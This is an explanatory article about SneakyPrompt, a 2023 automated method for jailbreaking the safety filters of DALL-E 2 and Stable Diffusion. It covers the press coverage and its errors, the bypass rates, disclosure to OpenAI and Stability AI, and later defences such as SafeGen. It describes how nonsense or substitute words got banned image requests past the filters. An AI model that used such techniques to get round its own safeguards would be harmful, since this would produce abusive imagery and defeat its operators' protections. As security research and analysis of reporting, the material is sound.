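# Press coverage and public discussion of SneakyPrompt, Yuchen Yang's 2023 jailbreak of AI image generators

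## What was SneakyPrompt, and how did it become news?

SneakyPrompt is research software for getting past the safeguards of AI image generators, and the short name of a 2023 paper about it. Yuchen Yang, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, wrote the paper with four co-authors. The software's automated search found odd wordings, often gibberish to a human reader, that the safeguards let through and the generators still turned into banned pictures. The researchers tested it on two of the best-known systems of the time, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. The paper went online in May 2023. The press began covering it in November, first on a photography news site and within a month in two technology magazines.

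### Image generators and their filters

A text-to-image model is an AI system that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most of the leading models in 2023 used a method known as diffusion. One component converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. Another starts with an image of random noise and, guided by those numbers, gradually removes the noise until a picture remains. This process does not separate acceptable subjects from unacceptable ones, so a model trained on violent or sexual pictures can produce such pictures too.

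Companies therefore add a safety filter, which checks the prompt, the picture or both and blocks banned content. This content is usually called NSFW ("not safe for work") and includes sexual, violent and otherwise disturbing material. What is banned varies by company. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) reports that DALL-E 2 blocked eleven categories, including hate, harassment, sexual content and self-harm. Stable Diffusion's filter covered seventeen concepts, and Midjourney, a rival generator, refused anything beyond a PG-13 film rating.

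Yang and her co-authors knew of no published classification of these filters, so they drew up their own, according to where the check happens:

- A filter on the prompt looks for forbidden words, or for phrases close to them in meaning. Some versions use a trained classifier for the job.
- A filter on the picture ignores the wording and sorts the finished image into acceptable or not.
- A filter on both compares text with image. Stable Diffusion's own filter belongs here: it measures how closely a finished picture matches the written descriptions of its seventeen concepts.

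A user whose request is blocked may get only a black rectangle. This filtering has a weakness, most obviously when the filter checks only the prompt. The filter and the model process the prompt separately, so a string that matches nothing on the filter's list may still lead the model to produce the kind of picture the filter is meant to block.

Stable Diffusion is open source, so anyone can inspect or replace its filter. OpenAI kept the workings of DALL-E 2's filter private, so outside researchers could only submit a prompt and see whether they got an image back.

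### Gibberish in the press of 2022

Journalists had written about prompts of this sort more than a year before they covered SneakyPrompt. In 2022 the AI news site The Decoder published *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary*, about work by Giannis Daras and colleagues at the University of Texas. When asked for a sign with particular words on it, DALL-E 2 tended to garble them. The researchers used garbled words from its pictures as new prompts, and some of them worked. Text from a picture of two farmers talking produced images of vegetables in one case and birds in another.

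The article was fairly careful about the "hidden vocabulary" in its headline. It said that robust examples were hard to find and that a single word often produced pictures with nothing obvious in common. One string produced birds or insects, depending on the style of image the user asked for. The article also reported the researchers' warning that such words might get past the filters on DALL-E 2's text input.

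Raphaël Millière, an AI researcher at Columbia University, got a similar result with a different method in August 2022. He made up his own words from pieces of real words in several languages, and DALL-E 2 responded with images of cliffs, insects, butterflies and rabbits. Whole sentences also worked, including one that produced a lizard eating a butterfly. Millière attributed this to the training images, some of which must have had labels in foreign languages, according to Discover's *Made-Up Words Trick AI Text-To-Image Generators*.

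Millière was blunter than the Texas group about filters. He told readers that his method could "in principle" offer an easy way round any filter that relied on a list of banned prompts, and he named violent, racist and pornographic images among the possible results. He had remedies to suggest too. Developers could strip unwanted material from the training data, or they could run every finished picture through a system that describes images in words and hold back any with a bad description. (The second of these is a filter on the picture, in the terms that Yang's team later used.)

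Neither article described anyone getting a banned picture out of DALL-E 2. Both treated it as something that might happen. Few people could try it at the time because DALL-E 2 was still in a closed trial, and OpenAI aimed to add 1,000 users a week, according to The Decoder. Within a year, by February 2023, Stable Diffusion had more than 10 million users a day, according to Yang and colleagues, who also cited Microsoft's plans to build DALL-E 2 into its Designer app and Edge browser.

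### What the 2023 paper added

SneakyPrompt cited Millière's work among earlier research showing that strange words can steer an image generator, and did not claim that discovery as its own. Its authors complained that almost nobody had studied the filters. Companies had put them into products used by millions of people, but researchers had no thorough account of how robust they were.

Javier Rando and colleagues had made the closest earlier attempt, reverse-engineering Stable Diffusion's filter and devising a way around it by hand. Yang's team tested their approach and measured a bypass rate (the share of attempts that get past a safety filter) of 23.51% on Stable Diffusion. None of Rando's prompts worked on DALL-E 2.

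Automation made a difference because a trick that someone works out by hand for one filter may be useless against the next, as those figures suggest, while an automated search can attack a filter whose design its operator has never seen. The number of requests also matters, since online generators often charge for each one. Yang and colleagues reported that their software needed fewer requests than existing attacks.

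The other addition was a stricter definition of success. Researchers already had automated tools for fooling programs that classify text, and such a tool might well get a prompt past a filter. But the resulting picture could be harmless, because the rewording had destroyed the meaning along with the forbidden word. Yang's team counted an attempt as a success only if the prompt passed the filter and the picture resembled what the blocked request would have produced. This tested whether the filters failed, whereas the 2022 experiments had shown only that gibberish could carry meaning.

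The team tested SneakyPrompt on the public online version of DALL-E 2, with OpenAI's own filter on, and obtained NSFW images. It also got past several open-source filters installed on a copy of Stable Diffusion. For milder examples in the body of the paper, the team added its own filter to DALL-E 2 that banned cats and dogs, then printed the images of cats and dogs that got through. The disturbing images are in an appendix.

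The paper describes SneakyPrompt as the first automated attack framework for testing safety filters in real use. The authors acknowledge that, at about the same time, Natalie Maus and colleagues built an automated method for finding prompts that mislead image generators, but that method did not target safety filters. The claim to be first seems fair if it is limited to automated attacks that directly test the filters.

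Yang, Bo Hui, Haolin Yuan and Yinzhi Cao worked at Johns Hopkins, and the fifth author, Neil Gong, was at Duke University. Yang was the first author, and The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *SneakyPrompt* (2023) described her as a third-year doctoral student advised by Cao. The quotations in the first press report came from Cao, a computer scientist who specialises in the security of the web, smartphones and machine learning. His curriculum vitae, Cao (2025), lists him as an associate professor and the technical director of the Johns Hopkins Information Security Institute.

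### From preprint to headlines

The paper first appeared on 20 May 2023 as a preprint, a paper posted publicly before formal publication. A second version followed on 27 May. The earliest known press report dates from 2 November, more than five months after the preprint was first posted.

That first report was *Researchers Say NSFW AI Images Can be Generated by Nonsense Prompts*, published by PetaPixel, a news site for photographers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news of harm from AI. Its entry on the work, *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023), is dated 1 November, a day before PetaPixel's report, so some account of the work was probably already in circulation. The entry's text, which is AI-generated, classes the event as an "incident", meaning that harm had already occurred,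 on the grounds that the harmful pictures existed. This is a stretch, because researchers made the pictures as part of a test.

The research was topical for PetaPixel because users of DALL-E, especially through Microsoft's Bing, were complaining that its filters blocked far too much. One user had asked for a "simple pencil sketch" of a cherry and received a content policy warning, and a number of users had staged an online protest the weekend before the article came out. The article therefore showed readers that the filters blocked harmless requests and also let nudity through. But the cherry request had gone to DALL-E 3, OpenAI's newer model, while the researchers had tested DALL-E 2.

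When PetaPixel's report appeared, the version of the paper online was still the one from May. The authors posted a revised version on 10 November, between that first report and the magazine coverage. The title also changed at some point, from *SneakyPrompt: Evaluating Robustness of Text-to-image Generative Models' Safety Filters* in the early text to *SneakyPrompt: Jailbreaking Text-to-image Generative Models* in the conference version. A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI system produce what its safeguards are meant to block, and the word was much more familiar to reporters than "robustness".

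MIT Technology Review was next, announcing its story in its daily newsletter for Friday 17 November, so the story came out that day or very shortly before. The newsletter item, by Williams (2023) in *What is death*, came second, after an essay on the biology of dying. In three short paragraphs, Williams named both companies and both models, called SneakyPrompt a new jailbreaking method, and mentioned that outside experts saw it as a warning to the whole industry.

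IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineers' association IEEE, ran an article in the same month. It was out by 26 November at the latest, when the link site Best of AI listed it in *AI Art Generators Can Be Fooled Into Making NSFW Images* (2023). The story then spread through summaries. Rigby summarised it in *AI Art Generators Can Be Fooled Into Making NSFW Images*, on a website for security researchers, and emphasised the authors' aim of improving the safeguards. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2023), a monthly round-up from a publisher of programming books, included SneakyPrompt in its December edition.

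The News-Letter, the student newspaper at the researchers' university, covered the story late. Annie Huang interviewed Yang for the article, and a library record of it, Huang (2023), in *SneakyPrompt*, dates its appearance on the student newswire UWIRE to 3 December.

Formal publication was still months away. The paper was scheduled for 20 May 2024, a year to the day after the preprint, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in San Francisco, one of the main academic conferences in computer security. The symposium's *Agenda* (2024) lists it last of eight papers in an afternoon session on "LLMs and Security" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots). Most of the other papers dealt with text. The exception was Nightshade, a University of Chicago project on corrupting the data that image generators learn from.

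Yang finished her doctorate at Johns Hopkins and in July 2025 became an assistant professor in the College of Information Sciences and Technology at Pennsylvania State University. Her Penn State profile cites the coverage in MIT Technology Review and IEEE Spectrum as a sign of her research's impact on society.

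## How accurately did the press report it?

Most reports correctly described the main finding, that an automated search had produced banned pictures on DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion despite their safety filters. The mistakes were in the details, but a few would have misled readers about the finding itself. Several outlets named image generators that the researchers had not tested, one swapped the two success rates, and the OECD's database listed the experiment as harm that had already happened.

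A reporter would normally read the paper's abstract first, so it is a convenient standard for checking press coverage. In it, Yang and colleagues name only two image generators, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They give no bypass rates there, so any percentages in the press came from the body of the paper or from the researchers themselves.

### Two magazines, two stories

Rhiannon Williams's article in MIT Technology Review was about weak guardrails, and she asked both the companies and outside experts for comment. Her emphasis was close to the paper's, since Yang and colleagues conclude that existing guardrails are "insufficient". IEEE Spectrum focused more on why an image generator would respond to gibberish as if it had meaning, which the abstract doesn't address.

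The fullest retelling of the Spectrum story is *AI Art Generators Can Be Manipulated to Generate Inappropriate Content*, on the site Multiplatform.AI. In it, Cao suggests that the models' training data included languages other than English, so a nonsense word might resemble a real word in one of them. Raphaël Millière had offered much the same explanation for his invented words in 2022. Ordinary English words could also stand in for "cat" or "dog" when the rest of the sentence was plainly about a pet, and Cao warned that the same word might mean something else in another sentence.

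Multiplatform.AI presented all this as conjecture, as did a newsletter version, Daily Bite's *Fooling AI To Create NSFW Images*. They were right to do so, because the paper's measurements show only that the filters rated the new prompts as harmless. On a scale where anything above 0.5 counts as NSFW, the original requests or their pictures averaged between 0.546 and 1.000, depending on the filter, and SneakyPrompt's versions averaged between 0.000 and 0.482.

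Both retellings also misleadingly compared the language side of an image generator to autocomplete. Autocomplete guesses the next word, whereas the text component of an image generator encodes a finished prompt, which can be any string of letters, even one no human would recognise as a word. The comparison makes Spectrum's puzzle look stranger than it is, but it does not affect the finding.

### Generators that nobody tested

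The most common error is naming Midjourney as a generator that SneakyPrompt could fool. Rigby, Best of AI, Multiplatform.AI, Daily Bite and MSPoweruser's *What is SneakyPrompt, an algorithm to trick GenAIs into producing NSFW cotent* all give it as an example, alongside DALL-E 2. The researchers ran their tests on DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

All five pieces appear to be based on the Spectrum story, so their mistakes are not independent. Multiplatform.AI and Daily Bite even open with nearly the same sentence. The pairing may well have been in Spectrum's own opening, perhaps just as two famous examples of an AI art generator, but an early rewrite could also have introduced it. Three of the five mention the tests on Stable Diffusion, so an attentive reader could work out what had happened. Rigby and Best of AI left Stable Diffusion out of their shorter summaries, so their readers would have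 blamed the wrong company.

This error changes the finding. Javier Rando's Stable Diffusion prompts did not work on DALL-E 2, which is a reason not to assume that Midjourney's filter would have failed too, although it may have.

The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, the student newspaper at the researchers' university, made a similar mistake. Its introduction to the interview with Yang names DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion as the vulnerable models, and its *Science & Technology* page repeats the wording. The paper reports results for DALL-E 2, not DALL-E 3. OpenAI released DALL-E 3 after the preprint came out, and many readers were using it by December 2023, so the error turned a result about an older model into a claim about the current one. PetaPixel named both models correctly.

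### What the percentages measure

Multiplatform.AI gave average bypass rates of about 96% for Stable Diffusion and 57% for DALL-E 2. Both figures match the paper's (96.37% and 57.15%), but they are easy to misread.

In the conference version of the paper, Yang and colleagues define the bypass rate as the share of adversarial prompts, meaning reworded requests produced by the software, that get past a filter. The 57% figure for DALL-E 2 is therefore not the chance that any single request succeeds, since the software needed an average of about 24 requests to arrive at each prompt, compared with about 15 for Stable Diffusion. It is also not the share of banned requests that get through in everyday use, because ordinary users were not running the software.

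The rate also leaves out what the pictures looked like. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues counted a prompt only if its image kept the banned meaning. In the conference version, they count every prompt that passes the filter and score the pictures separately, although the percentages are the same in both versions. The separate score measures the distance between two sets of pictures, so a lower score means a closer match. The earlier version reports a distance of about 108 for Stable Diffusion with its original filter and 164 for DALL-E 2. Some of that gap probably arises because the researchers had made the reference pictures with Stable Diffusion.

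The 57% understates the problem in one respect. It covers only the first use of each prompt, and on DALL-E 2 every prompt that worked once worked again when the researchers reused it. On Stable Diffusion with its original filter, only about 69% worked again. That model starts from different random noise each time, so the same words can produce a picture that the filter catches.

The 96% reported in the press is an average over six filters, only one of which came with Stable Diffusion. The researchers installed the other five, including one that blocked only cats and dogs. The rate against Stable Diffusion's own filter was 100%, so the press figure slightly understated how badly that filter did. The lowest of the six rates was 79%.

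Multiplatform.AI had a third number, about 33% for earlier attempts to beat Stable Diffusion's filter by hand. This is in the paper too, but putting it beside the 96% exaggerates the improvement. In the conference version, the 33% comes from re-using other researchers' published prompts against the original filter, and SneakyPrompt's own result for re-used prompts against that filter is the 69% above. That is still twice as good. (The earlier text has 33.30% for the first use of Rando's prompts and 23.51% for repeated use, which is where the lower figure for his work comes from.)

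MSPoweruser, a news site about Microsoft products, swapped the two main percentages, giving 96% for DALL-E 2 and 57% for Stable Diffusion. A hurried writer could have matched the first number to the first name if the Spectrum article, like Multiplatform.AI's, mentioned "DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion" in one sentence and then gave the rates in the opposite order.

The swap is the worst numerical error in the coverage, because it makes OpenAI's commercial service look almost defenceless and the open model fairly sturdy. In fact, DALL-E 2's filter was the hardest to bypass of the seven the team attacked. Five of the six earlier methods they tried against it failed every time, and the sixth succeeded 1% of the time. The researchers call their own 57% "relatively low" and stress that nobody had got real NSFW images past that filter before.

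The swap also hides a practical difference between the two rates. Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can remove its filter, as the researchers did to make their reference pictures, so a method for bypassing it gives them little they did not already have. DALL-E 2 users could not remove the filter because OpenAI ran it on its own service, so bypassing it more than half the time was the more surprising result. MSPoweruser's readers would have wrongly concluded that DALL-E 2's filter nearly always failed, and would not have known that it held up better than Stable Diffusion's.

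All of these rates are for filters as they were in 2023. Researchers have since got past newer ones. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) relayed a BBC report about ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, and gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) covered an attack on recent image models from OpenAI and Google.

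### Muddled examples

The paper's milder examples, in which an extra filter banned cats and dogs, confused several reporters.

MSPoweruser told readers that two nonsense words stood for "naked" and "man", when DALL-E 2 had treated both as "cat". Its example prompt would therefore have asked for a "cat cat" riding a bike. This was the article's only example, though its general point still holds. Multiplatform.AI and Daily Bite reported correctly that such words produced innocent pictures, but they left out the extra filter, so readers could not easily tell why anyone would need nonsense words to get a picture of a cat. DailyAI's *SneakyPrompts can jailbreak Stable Diffusion and DALL-E* (2023) handled this best. It asked readers to imagine that the two animals were taboo, and then gave a real NSFW example separately.

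PetaPixel told readers that a single nonsense word had produced naked people and that another had produced a murder scene. In the paper, the second word replaces one term in a longer sentence, the rest of which already describes a killing in detail. The nonsense word got the request past the filter but did not have to supply the whole scene. PetaPixel's version distorts the finding by implying that such words work on their own, when their meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text.

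To its credit, PetaPixel tried the words itself and reported that they had not produced NSFW content. This is fairly weak evidence, because the article does not specify which version of DALL-E the site used or whether it entered the full sentences, and OpenAI might have changed the filter by then.

ZME Science, which drew on Williams's article, listed blocking nonsensical prompts among the researchers' proposed defences. On its own, this suggests that a dictionary check might solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tested a filter that rejected any prompt containing a non-English word, and it lowered the bypass rate by only 3.75% on average, because SneakyPrompt could switch to ordinary English words. The retellings of Spectrum's article at least mentioned that ordinary words could also work, so their readers had a better chance of seeing why a dictionary check would not be enough.

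### The OECD's "incident"

The OECD's monitor described the experiment accurately but put it in the wrong category. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an event that could plausibly lead to harm, but has not done so, as a hazard rather than an incident. Harms include injury, human rights violations, and damage to property or communities. The experiment demonstrated a weakness in a laboratory, which closely fits the definition of a hazard.

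The OECD entry lists psychological and reputational harm to the general public, but it identifies nobody who was harmed. Those labels would have been reasonable if someone had used SneakyPrompt to spread a fake picture of a real person.

Software most likely made this decision. Under the procedure the OECD adopted in November 2024, one OpenAI model screens out unrelated news, a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards, and a third writes the title and summary from up to three news articles. The SneakyPrompt story was a year old by then, but the OECD was also relabelling older entries in the same way. It warns users that it does not check the accuracy of third-party information and that entries do not represent its official views. These warnings are reasonable, but a researcher who simply counts the incidents in the database will still include SneakyPrompt.

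### Slips that left the finding intact

The News-Letter also mistakenly gave the "Jailbreaking" title as the older of the paper's two. This would matter to someone looking up the paper or studying how its framing changed, but it doesn't affect the result.

DailyAI called SneakyPrompt a "brute-force approach". The researchers tested a brute-force search for comparison, and it needed an average of 1,094 requests per prompt against Stable Diffusion's original filter, while SneakyPrompt needed fewer than ten. The label therefore obscures the efficiency claimed in the abstract, although DailyAI correctly explained that the software learned from earlier attempts. DailyAI also said the paper contained none of the explicit pictures, but some were in the appendix.

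DailyAI and ZME Science both reproduced a nonsense word from the same example, but their spellings differ by one letter, so at least one of them must have copied it wrongly. A reader who tried the misspelt version would have been testing a different prompt from the researchers'.

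## What did the researchers and outside experts say it meant?

Yinzhi Cao and Neil Gong told reporters that the experiments showed how poorly image generators were protected. Two outside experts quoted by MIT Technology Review had wider worries, about fake pictures in wartime and about flawed AI tools ending up inside other software. The experiments support the criticism of the filters but give weaker support to the warnings about fakes, which the team had not tested.

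Yuchen Yang, the paper's first author, is almost absent from this discussion. PetaPixel and MIT Technology Review quoted her colleagues but not her. She gave an interview to Annie Huang of The Johns Hopkins News-Letter in December 2023, but its full text is not readily available. The newspaper's science page and Huang's website have only the opening paragraph, which contains none of Yang's words. A photo caption describes her subject as "the exploitation of AI safety systems" but doesn't give her views on it. Her Penn State profile mentions only a broad aim, to help people deploy AI systems "aligned with societal values".

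### Were the filters doing enough?

Cao told PetaPixel that the systems were "just not doing enough to block NSFW content" and that people could take advantage of them. Gong similarly told MIT Technology Review that existing guardrails were insufficient. Both were right about the systems the team tested, since every filter it attacked let through more than half of the reworded prompts.

Whether a filter does "enough" depends on whom it is supposed to stop. It might deter a curious user who types in a crude request but fail against someone with purpose-built software, which is the case the experiments tested. PetaPixel reported the researchers' view that anyone could get past the filters "with the right code", but most users would never have that code.

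### Fake politicians and wartime pictures

Cao also gave PetaPixel the example of a picture that seems to show a politician or celebrity misbehaving. He said people might believe it even if it was false.

The experiments did not confirm Cao's warning, because Yang and colleagues set out to produce NSFW pictures and did not measure whether viewers took any of them for real. The warning is still plausible. In milder tests the software got past a filter that banned only cats and dogs, so the method is not limited to nudity and gore and might also get past a filter on the names of public figures. But a fake picture of a politician also has to look like that person, and a made-up word that produces a good picture of a cat may not produce a particular person's face.

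Alex Polyakov told MIT Technology Review that image generators whose safeguards could be bypassed were especially worrying when people might use them to fake scenes of war. Polyakov runs Adversa AI, which sells AI security, so he has a commercial interest in people taking the problem seriously. His example is closer than Cao's to what the team produced, because their NSFW pictures included violent ones. But many effective wartime fakes would not need a jailbreak, because a picture of a bombed building or a crowd of refugees may contain nothing that an NSFW filter is designed to catch.

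European law now covers one harm of this kind, sexual pictures of real people made without their consent, though nothing suggests that SneakyPrompt played a part in the law. The ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It applies to AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It would not cover a fake picture of a politician taking a bribe. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Providers also need adequate technical safeguards against the banned material, such as ways of detecting abuse, according to Kitson's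 *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

### The opposite complaint

Many users at the time thought the filters were too strict. When DALL-E 3 refused to draw a cherry for one of them, the refusal came with a warning that more violations could lead to automatic suspension, so false alarms could make an innocent user lose access.

Any filter can miss banned content or block innocent content. Many filters give each prompt or picture a score and block everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more banned content, but it also blocks more innocent requests, which usually far outnumber banned ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 10,000 of them ask for banned content, and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would turn away 9,900 innocent requests, almost one for every banned request.

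In *SafeGen*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how often Stable Diffusion's usual filter missed explicit pictures and how often it blocked innocent ones. Eighty-two adults looked at 100 pictures that the model had produced from adversarial prompts with the filter on, and on average they considered about 22% of them sexually explicit. The filter very rarely blocked an innocent picture. Li's team thought the two results were connected, because keeping the filter usable made it less safe.

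The team also tried a tool that detects nudity and covers it with a mosaic, and it did badly on both counts. Participants still judged about 46% of the resulting pictures explicit, partly because some found a picture suggestive even with the mosaic, and the tool also covered up many innocent pictures. Participants' opinions differed a good deal, so the number of mistakes depends on who judges the pictures.

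Cao and the DALL-E 3 users could both have been right, especially as they were talking about different models. But the evidence for over-blocking is much weaker. A screenshot and an online protest show that people were annoyed, but don't show how often DALL-E 3 refused innocent requests.

A stricter cut-off would also have done little to stop SneakyPrompt. On at least one filter, its prompts had an average score of about zero, so any cut-off low enough to catch them would have blocked nearly everything else too, and ordinary users would have been affected most. If "not doing enough" meant that companies should simply make their existing filters stricter, it was poor advice, because they needed a different kind of safeguard.

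### Cao's promise to work on defences

An obvious objection to such research is that publishing an attack helps attackers. Cao replied that "breaking things is part of making things stronger", according to *AI Art Generators Can Be Manipulated to Generate Inappropriate Content*, the retelling of IEEE Spectrum's article. He said his group had previously found vulnerabilities in thousands of websites and was now looking for them in AI models. He told PetaPixel that improving the defences was "part of our future work".

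Yang soon worked on one as second author of the SafeGen paper, which came out in April 2024, a month before the conference where SneakyPrompt was due to appear. It is only partly the follow-up that Cao had promised, because Cao and Gong did not co-write it and Yang's six co-authors were all at Zhejiang University in China.

SafeGen changes the image generator itself instead of adding a filter. Some layers of Stable Diffusion connect the picture to the prompt, and others relate the parts of the picture to one another. Li's team retrained only the second group, using 100 sets of three pictures: a nude, the same nude under a thick mosaic, and an ordinary photograph of people. After this training, the model tends to turn nudity into a mosaic however the user words the prompt, so odd wordings like SneakyPrompt's should be much less effective.

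The team tested SafeGen on several sets of prompts, including 400 it made by reproducing SneakyPrompt. This is the best evidence for Cao's argument, because the attack gave the developers of a defence realistic prompts to test it on. The team released SafeGen's code but shared the test prompts only with researchers who had approval from their institutions.

On the SneakyPrompt prompts, SafeGen reduced the number of exposed body parts by about 98% compared with unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the standard filter reduced it by about 71%. Human judges considered fewer than 0.1% of SafeGen's pictures explicit.

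Those figures probably overstate how well SafeGen works. In a smaller test in the same paper, SafeGen achieved 92.8% on its own and reached 98.2% only when combined with another defence at its strictest setting. That combination made harmless pictures match their prompts less closely, which is the same trade-off as before. The team also seems to have tested SafeGen on prompts that SneakyPrompt had already found, so an attacker who ran a new search against SafeGen itself might do better.

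Other researchers have been less impressed with SafeGen. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports that it removed between 59% and 92% of nudity, depending on the prompt set. *PromptSafe* (2025) criticises it for often producing vague or meaningless pictures. Each paper promotes a rival defence, so its authors had a reason to look for weaknesses, but a drop in performance on unfamiliar prompts is unsurprising.

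SafeGen wrongly altered fewer than 1.4% of 1,500 innocent pictures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can over-censor, such as by blurring a nude sculpture. They say that adding sculptures and men in beach shorts to the innocent training pictures helped. They designed SafeGen only for sexual content, so it would not stop the fake images of politicians that Cao described or Polyakov's wartime scenes. People who already have the original Stable Diffusion can also keep using it.

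### From two generators to a whole industry

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that developers had to consider the risks of putting tools with known security flaws into larger software systems. Yang's team had not tested any larger system, but the concern was timely because Microsoft was planning in 2023 to build DALL-E 2 into other products. Any such product would have the generator's weaknesses unless its maker added protection.

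Some makers may have added plenty of filtering of their own. Complaints about over-blocking came especially from Bing users, which could mean that Bing blocked more than the generator inside it did, or just that Bing had a lot of users.

Polyakov and others treated the work as a warning to the whole industry, which is a broad conclusion to draw from tests on two models, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The best argument for generalising is that the team attacked filters of several different designs, one of them secret, and none held up well. Any company with a similar filter had good reason to worry.

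The percentages apply much less well to other models. Stability AI had retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on data from which it had filtered NSFW pictures. In Li's tests with SneakyPrompt prompts, that version produced 54% to 65% fewer exposed body parts than version 1.4, but still a lot of nudity. DALL-E 3 used a language model that could soften a harmful prompt before the generator drew anything, while DALL-E 2 relied on more conventional methods such as lists of blocked words. A bypass rate for DALL-E 2 is therefore a poor guide to DALL-E 3, and it would be a worse one to the generators of 2026.

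The broader claim, that determined attackers can get past such safeguards, has held up better. In 2026, Jiang, Hu and colleagues, a team that includes Yang, Cao and Gong, still found in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* that image generators' defences "remain vulnerable".

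## What were OpenAI and Stability AI told, and what did they do?

Yuchen Yang and her co-authors told both companies about their attack. Stability AI talked to them and wanted to work on better filters, while OpenAI did not reply. By mid-November 2023 the prompts printed in the paper had stopped working on DALL-E 2, but OpenAI had not said whether it had fixed anything.

### The disclosure and the code

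Security researchers usually practise responsible disclosure, which means telling a product's maker about a flaw before publicising it, so that the maker has time to fix it. Yang and colleagues describe their disclosure in a passage on ethics at the end of the paper's introduction. They contacted OpenAI through its online portal and by email but heard nothing back. They told Stability AI in a Zoom discussion, after which the company wanted to develop stronger filters with them.

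The researchers also consulted their Institutional Review Board, the university committee that checks research involving people, which found the study exempt. An exemption normally means that a study poses too little risk to participants to need a full review, and is not a judgement on whether to publish an attack.

The passage has no dates, but it appears in the revised text of 10 November 2023, so the team had contacted both companies by then. The May text doesn't include the passage, though the team could have contacted them before May without mentioning it. The team may have added the passage because security conferences often expect authors to discuss ethics.

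The missing date matters because the code came out early. The May version of the paper already described SneakyPrompt as open source, linked to the code and included examples of prompts that had worked. If the team contacted the companies after that, the companies had no advance notice before the paper's readers. They may still have had time before the wider public heard about it, since the first known press report came more than five months after May and only days after late October.

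Yang's team put the list of 200 banned requests used in its tests behind a password, according to a copy of the project's code page. Anyone who wants the list must email the team and state their research purpose and institution. The copy mentions the press coverage, so it dates from after the original release, and the team may have added the restriction later too. The list is less dangerous than the software, which is open to everyone, because it contains requests that filters were supposed to block, while the software finds ways round the filters.

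*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks on chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, did the reverse. It withheld the prompts that worked, but gave the companies no notice before publication, on the grounds that the general tactics were already widely known. SneakyPrompt was a new method, so Yang's team had stronger reasons both to warn the companies and to wait before releasing the code.

### What the companies told the press

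In November 2023, MIT Technology Review asked both companies about the research. OpenAI declined to comment and pointed the magazine to safety pages on its website. Stability AI said it was working with the researchers on better defences, and that it also filtered its training data and labelled images made on its platform.

OpenAI's refusal to comment is compatible with the researchers' statement that it never replied to them. The researchers had reported a flaw through a portal and an email address, probably weeks or months before the magazine asked for comment. The magazine would have contacted the press office, which could answer a reporter without knowing whether anyone had answered the researchers. OpenAI could also have replied to Yang's team after the team finished the November text. Neither the refusal nor the reported silence shows whether OpenAI's engineers had read the report.

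Stability AI gave a fuller answer, but only the joint work on defences was a direct response to SneakyPrompt. The company had released Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on filtered data, in December 2022, months before the preprint. Labels help people recognise a picture as AI-generated, but they don't stop a generator from producing it.

Stability AI was similarly friendly to other researchers who reported a flaw. *SurrogatePrompt* (2023), about a different attack on image generators, reproduces letters from Stability AI and Midjourney. Stability AI expressed "sincere gratitude" for a report about DreamStudio, its online image service, and said the report had helped it find ways to strengthen its safeguards. Midjourney replied more coolly that it had taken the results "under advisement". Neither letter mentions a specific change, so Stability AI's thanks are not evidence that it fixed the flaw.

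It is unclear whether the collaboration with Yang's team produced anything. The paper says only that Stability AI wanted to work together, without naming a filter or deadline. SafeGen, the defence Yang helped develop in 2024, does not appear to be the result, because all her co-authors on it were at Zhejiang University.

### Did OpenAI fix the problem?

On 2 November, PetaPixel reported the first known retest, which failed. About two weeks later, MIT Technology Review reported that the published prompts no longer worked on DALL-E 2, but that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was still vulnerable.

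ZME Science went further, writing that OpenAI "has updated its models to counter SneakyPrompt". A blog post from Adversa AI, the security company run by Alex Polyakov, also credited OpenAI with updating DALL-E 2 to resist such manipulation. DailyAI was more careful, reporting on 18 November that the prompts had stopped working on DALL-E 2 but that neither company had said anything about a fix. The evidence does not establish that OpenAI made one, because a prompt can stop working for several reasons.

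OpenAI may have blocked the published words. *Exposing the Guardrails*, a 2025 study of the filters in DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, reports that DALL-E 2 used a list of blocked terms, so adding them would have been easy. This would have stopped people who copied prompts from the SneakyPrompt paper, but not anyone who ran the software, which could look for new words.

OpenAI may also have changed the model or its filter for unrelated reasons. A made-up word works because of how a particular model converts text into numbers, so an unrelated update could stop it from working.

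The retests may not have used the system that the researchers attacked. PetaPixel could have used either DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3, because OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the newer model's risks and safeguards, is dated 3 October, a month before PetaPixel's article. MIT Technology Review specified DALL-E 2, so its result is more informative. But Yang's team had used DALL-E 2 through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use the model, and OpenAI may have applied different checks on its website.

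Chance is the least likely explanation for DALL-E 2, because the researchers' successful prompts had all worked there again. The researchers also expected prompts to keep getting past a text filter "as long as the filter is not updated".

MIT Technology Review's result therefore probably means that something had changed at OpenAI since the researchers' tests. It doesn't show whether SneakyPrompt was the reason, or whether the change would have stopped a new attack. Running the software again on DALL-E 2 would have shown whether it could still find new prompts, but none of these outlets reported such a test.

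### Why Stability AI could not recall its model

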